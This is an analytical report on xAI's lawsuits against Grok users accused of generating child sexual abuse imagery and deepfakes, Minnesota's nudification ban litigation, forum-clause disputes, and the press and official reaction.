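The US Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 that largely supported xAI's criticism of Minnesota's ban but took no position on whether the judge should block it. The department objected that the ban, unlike federal law, applies to companies that didn't act knowingly and to images made with the consent of the person shown. It also warned that differing state rules could hold back the AI industry.

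Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's nudification law on July 31 and again on September 4. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law to sue, and he thought it would have sued sooner if it truly feared irreparable harm. But he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News (2026) reported.

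xAI appealed, and on October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That was a real victory for xAI, but the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. It is the latest reported ruling. It doesn't establish that the law is unconstitutional, or that suing users entitles xAI to a safe harbor.

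### The attempt to move the San Jose case to Texas

xAI also wanted a Texas court to hear the class action that began in January. It relied on a forum clause, a contract term that fixes where the two sides can sue each other. X's terms have sent users to the federal courts of northern Texas since November 2024. X's headquarters are in Texas but outside that district, and Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping".

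The Supreme Court held in Atlantic Marine (2013) that judges must enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases, so people usually fight over whether they agreed to it. xAI pointed to the three X users' clicks on "Got it" and to three other judges in the same California district who had enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI hadn't produced a screenshot of either sign-up page and had revised the terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when Twitter's terms didn't bind users to later changes. The fourth plaintiff doesn't appear to use X.

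Judge Pitts refused the transfer on September 28. The transfer would have sent the case to the district where O'Connor is handling the Harwood and St. Clair suits. It could also have changed which law applied, because after a transfer under a forum clause, the new court uses its own state's rules to decide which law governs. A California judge will now deal with Grok's design while a Texas judge deals with Harwood's contract, and neither has to follow the other's rulings.

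Under such a clause, even a victim who only asks Grok to remove a picture may have to sue in Musk's preferred court, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue in*.

xAI relies on the same kind of agreement to claim money from users and to choose the court in victims' cases. Grok's screens give weak notice of these agreements, so xAI could lose on both points.

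### What xAI's own complaints could be used to prove

In January, Musk posted that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, adding "Literally zero." xAI now alleges that Harwood used Grok to make CSAM during a ten-week period that includes the day of that post.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Musk described what he knew and xAI may have discovered Harwood's alleged conduct later. But victims' lawyers can generally use what a company says in one lawsuit as evidence against it in another. xAI could try to explain its statement, but it would struggle to convince a San Jose jury that Grok doesn't produce such images after telling a Texas court that it did.

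The state attorneys general may benefit most, because they accuse the Musk companies of misleading the public. They will want to know when xAI first learned that Grok had made CSAM. If internal records showed that staff knew before January 14, Musk's denial would look much worse, particularly in New Mexico, which is suing Musk personally. The NCMEC total alone can't show when xAI knew, because it isn't broken down by month and some reports may concern pictures that people uploaded or requests that Grok refused.

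SpaceX's prospectus could cause a similar problem. In a passage that Minnesota quoted, SpaceX warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what outsiders do with its AI. xAI's lawyers would have to reconcile that warning with the Harwood complaint, which gives a detailed account of one user's requests and the refusals the user received.

#### A user who fights back

Each side in a federal civil case can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Harwood or Bloodworth could ask for records of what Grok refused and produced, the date employees first noticed the account, and internal tests of the safeguards.

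xAI would probably object that a contract case is only about whether the user broke the rules. That objection is weaker because xAI also wants compensation for damage to its reputation. A defendant could fairly ask what xAI knew about the millions of images that other people made, since those hurt Grok's reputation too.

A judge could keep sensitive documents confidential, and the victims can request much of the same material in their own cases. Suing users adds the risk that evidence will come out earlier, or that xAI's employees will give different answers in different courts.

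Both men face pending criminal charges, which gives them strong reasons not to start that fight. xAI can also normally drop a federal lawsuit without the judge's permission, and keep the right to sue again, until a defendant files an answer or asks for judgment.

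## How was the strategy received?

Most of the published reaction to the user suits was critical. Nearly all of it came from journalists and commentators in July, after xAI sued Harwood. No child-safety group or rival AI company takes a position on either suit in the coverage. The only official response came from Minnesota, whose lawyers used the suits against xAI in court. People have criticized Grok itself far more, but much of that criticism is irrelevant to whether xAI should sue its users.

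### xAI's own case

xAI made its argument mainly in the Harwood complaint, which starts from Musk's warning in early January that users would face consequences for making illegal content (The A.V. Club dates it January 3, Maruf January 6). The complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", a phrase that Tech Brew quotes. In xAI's account, the company set a clear rule and Harwood broke it, so the lawsuit is one more form of enforcement.

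Musk had set out much of this on January 14. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, he wrote that Grok refuses illegal requests and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts ever produces something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The idea that users should also cover xAI's legal bills came later.

xAI has said little about the suits outside court. Its spokespeople did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about the Harwood case on July 15. X's reply to Virginia and Oregon in November was an obvious chance to bring the suits up. In the passages that Harrison Dupré quotes, X accuses the people who misused Grok of "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and says they should face prosecution. That is the same accusation xAI makes against Harwood and Bloodworth, but those passages mention neither the lawsuits nor any demand for money. Perhaps the company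 did not want to draw attention to cases in which no judge had ruled.

The best evidence for xAI's account is its enforcement record. The A.V. Club, citing Ars Technica, wrote that the company had assisted in Harwood's arrest. But Harrison Dupré reports that, according to NCMEC, xAI almost always leaves key information out of its tips about AI-generated CSAM, making more than 90% of them useless. She doesn't say what period this covers. If that rate held for all 73,604 reports in the complaint, only about 7,400 would have been usable, with one arrest for every 30 of those. The total number of reports would then be a poor measure of diligence, though the arrests would still count in xAI's favor.

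### Is there a case for suing offenders?

Nobody quoted in the coverage fully endorses xAI's strategy. The technology press was the mildest. Engadget took the Harwood suit as a message that xAI is willing to sue over misuse. Tech Brew called it one way for the company to show it was doing something, and said a win could set a precedent that users are responsible for how they use an AI's built-in features.

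The most useful support comes from a critic, Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's article. He has long argued that the law should hold users, rather than platforms, responsible for what users do online. He also wrote that if the allegations hold up, Harwood did something "genuinely monstrous". So he accepts much of xAI's premise but objects to xAI being the company that invokes it.

Deterrence is another possible reason to sue, but a weak one in these two cases. Both of the men xAI has sued face CSAM charges, and someone who isn't deterred by years in prison is unlikely to be deterred by having to pay xAI's legal costs. A lawsuit might do more to deter people who make sexual deepfakes of adults, since the criminal penalties for that can be light. In Arkansas, for example, a first offense is a misdemeanor.

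### Does xAI shift the blame?

The most common criticism was that xAI was blaming users for a problem it had helped create. Masnick compared the company to a comedy sketch character who, dressed as a hot dog, joins the search for whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car. He noted that Musk had joined the January trend by having Grok edit a picture of himself, and that xAI's legal complaint leaves out how the company built and promoted the tool.

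A plaintiff has no duty to list its own faults, and Musk was free to alter his own picture, which Masnick partly concedes. The omission matters more if Harwood never responds to the suit, because then nobody will tell the judge about the company's conduct.

Stanciuc wrote that the suit "produces a defendant who is not xAI" while courts elsewhere were considering whether xAI should be the defendant. Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking group BOOM, called Harwood an ideal test case because nobody could root for him. It also linked the suit's timing to the Tennessee class action, whose plaintiffs had just added the Wyoming woman's allegations. Deepfake Watch and Minnesota's lawyers both date that amendment to July 7, a week before xAI sued Harwood. The amendment could have prompted the suit, but Harwood's arrest in February had already given xAI a reason to sue.

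In October, Josh Olds made the underlying argument in more detail in *Elon Musk’s Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep ‘nudifying’ images* (2026), though he was writing about Minnesota's ban and not the user suits. He pointed out that xAI's own processors in its own data centers generate each picture, while the user contributes no skill. The obvious reply is that the user picks the victim and decides to abuse the picture, which takes no skill, so xAI and the user can both be at fault.

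Most critics attacked the lawsuit as a whole, which made their objection easier to dismiss than it should have been. xAI wants two things from each man: a court finding that he broke the rules, and payment of its defense costs. The finding doesn't shift any blame, because the rules were his to follow, but the payment can, because the people suing xAI also accuse the company of failures of its own.

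Ars Technica went furthest, describing the Harwood and Minnesota suits as an attempt to "sue its way out" of a reckoning. xAI's January suit against Ashley St. Clair also fits that description, and Fortune (2026) wrote that her dispute with the company "got unpleasant quickly". But the three cases differ. Challenging a state law in court is ordinary for a company, and an appeals court has since put Minnesota's ban on hold. The phrase fits the user suits least well, because winning them wouldn't stop anyone else from suing xAI.

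### Should xAI fix Grok first?

Even a company that accepts its full share of the blame could sue too early, while its product is still unsafe. The A.V. Club argued that by suing Harwood, xAI was admitting that people could still make CSAM with Grok. This overstates what the lawsuit shows, because the conduct xAI alleges ended in February and the article appeared in July. The article also said that Musk had declined to update the safeguards, although xAI had tightened them in January.

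Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM* made a better version of the argument, which was that one lawsuit against a man police had already arrested can't deal with a problem that led xAI to suspend 52,222 accounts. The article assumed that all the suspensions were for illegal content, which the quoted parts of the complaint don't establish. It was written partly for adult performers, whose public photographs are easy to use for deepfakes, and it advised them to watermark their pictures and post only low-resolution copies. Potential victims would have to do that work themselves, and suing Harwood doesn't reduce it.

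xAI can fairly answer that it doesn't have to choose. It can improve its filters and sue offenders at the same time, and X said in November that it had "acted promptly" to strengthen Grok's protections. How good that answer is depends on whether the January changes worked. Harwood allegedly went on for five weeks after them, and the Arkansas images may date from April.

Stanciuc asked whether a company should release an image model at all if a persistent amateur can get it to make this material. He treated xAI's reports to NCMEC as evidence both that the filter works and that the problem is very large. Deepfake Watch compared xAI with Meta, which says it removed 13 million pieces of child-exploitation content in the last three months of 2025 and found more than 96% of it before anyone complained. Meta still lost a series of child-safety cases in 2026. Those cases concerned a social network,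 not an image generator, but they suggest that a company can enforce its rules on a huge scale and still lose in court over how it designed its product.

### Could the demand take money from victims?

Published criticism hardly mentions the complaint most specific to xAI's demand, that xAI and the victims might end up competing for the same man's savings. Masnick wrote that the victims "deserve real justice", and Riverfront Times objected that xAI had put its own legal risk and reputation in the same sentence as the harm to the people depicted, but neither made this argument. Many of the July articles didn't mention the demand for defense costs, so their readers had no reason to think of it.

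xAI's best reply is that victims can sue xAI too, and that it has far more money than any user. A family that wins $1 million from the company doesn't need the photographer's savings. But that only helps people who win. If xAI defeats a family's lawsuit, the family gets nothing from the company and can turn only to the user, whom xAI is also asking to pay for the lawyers who beat them. The conflict is therefore worst for the victims who have already lost once.

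### What have lawyers said?

Very little about the user suits themselves. Prime's summary of Politico's article names no legal expert.

Lawyers for people suing xAI have mostly spoken about their own cases. KQED reported criticism from Eric Goldman and the law firm Berger Montague of the attempt to move the San Jose case to Texas. Similar doubts apply to the Harwood suit.

The photography press mostly reported the suits without taking sides. PetaPixel covered both, and gen-ai.news, summarizing PetaPixel's August article, said xAI was "going on the offensive" instead of quietly banning a user. Neither outlet is known to have asked photographers for their views, although Bloodworth's case involves photographs that families had paid a professional to take.

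### How far did the story spread?

At least 17 outlets covered or commented on the Harwood suit in July, including the Guardian in Britain, Al Jazeera in Qatar, Sostav.ru in Russia, Deepfake Watch in India and many in the United States. Much of the early coverage came from Reuters. An Indiana radio station and the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News, in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026), published the agency's story within about an hour of each other. Quartz (2026) cited Reuters on how unusual the case was. The News International, another Pakistani outlet, ran its own short version, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026).

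The August coverage was much smaller. About seven outlets in the United States, Greece and Russia carried the story, most of them repeating PetaPixel or Politico. Local outlets in Arkansas may also have carried it. The second suit was arguably more important because it involved a better-known defendant and families who were already in court, but it was not the first of its kind.

### Did officials or rival companies respond?

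Minnesota's attorney general used the Harwood suit to argue against xAI in court. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), filed on July 31, four days after xAI sued the state, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited an article about the suit and argued that xAI couldn't claim to speak for its users while suing them. It added that xAI's own rules already prohibit what the state's ban targets. The office took no position in the brief on whether a company should be able to make users pay its legal costs.

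Jess Hanson, who wrote the House bill for Minnesota's AI nudification ban, called it "absolutely disgusting" that xAI was fighting a law meant to protect children (Minnesota House of Representatives, *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Her statement was about xAI's lawsuit against the ban, and no legislator is on record about the demands on Harwood and Bloodworth.

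Readers could also mistake two entries in the OECD's incident database for official criticism. One of them, *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026), says that the Harwood suit "highlights failures" in Grok's safeguards. Software generated that summary, and the page carries a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the views of the OECD or its member countries.

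gen-ai.news suggested that xAI's approach could influence how other AI companies respond to misuse. So far, none has said publicly that it will ask users to pay for its defense. Many platforms already have indemnity clauses that they could try to use in the same way, and they have good reason to wait for a ruling in Texas before they decide.
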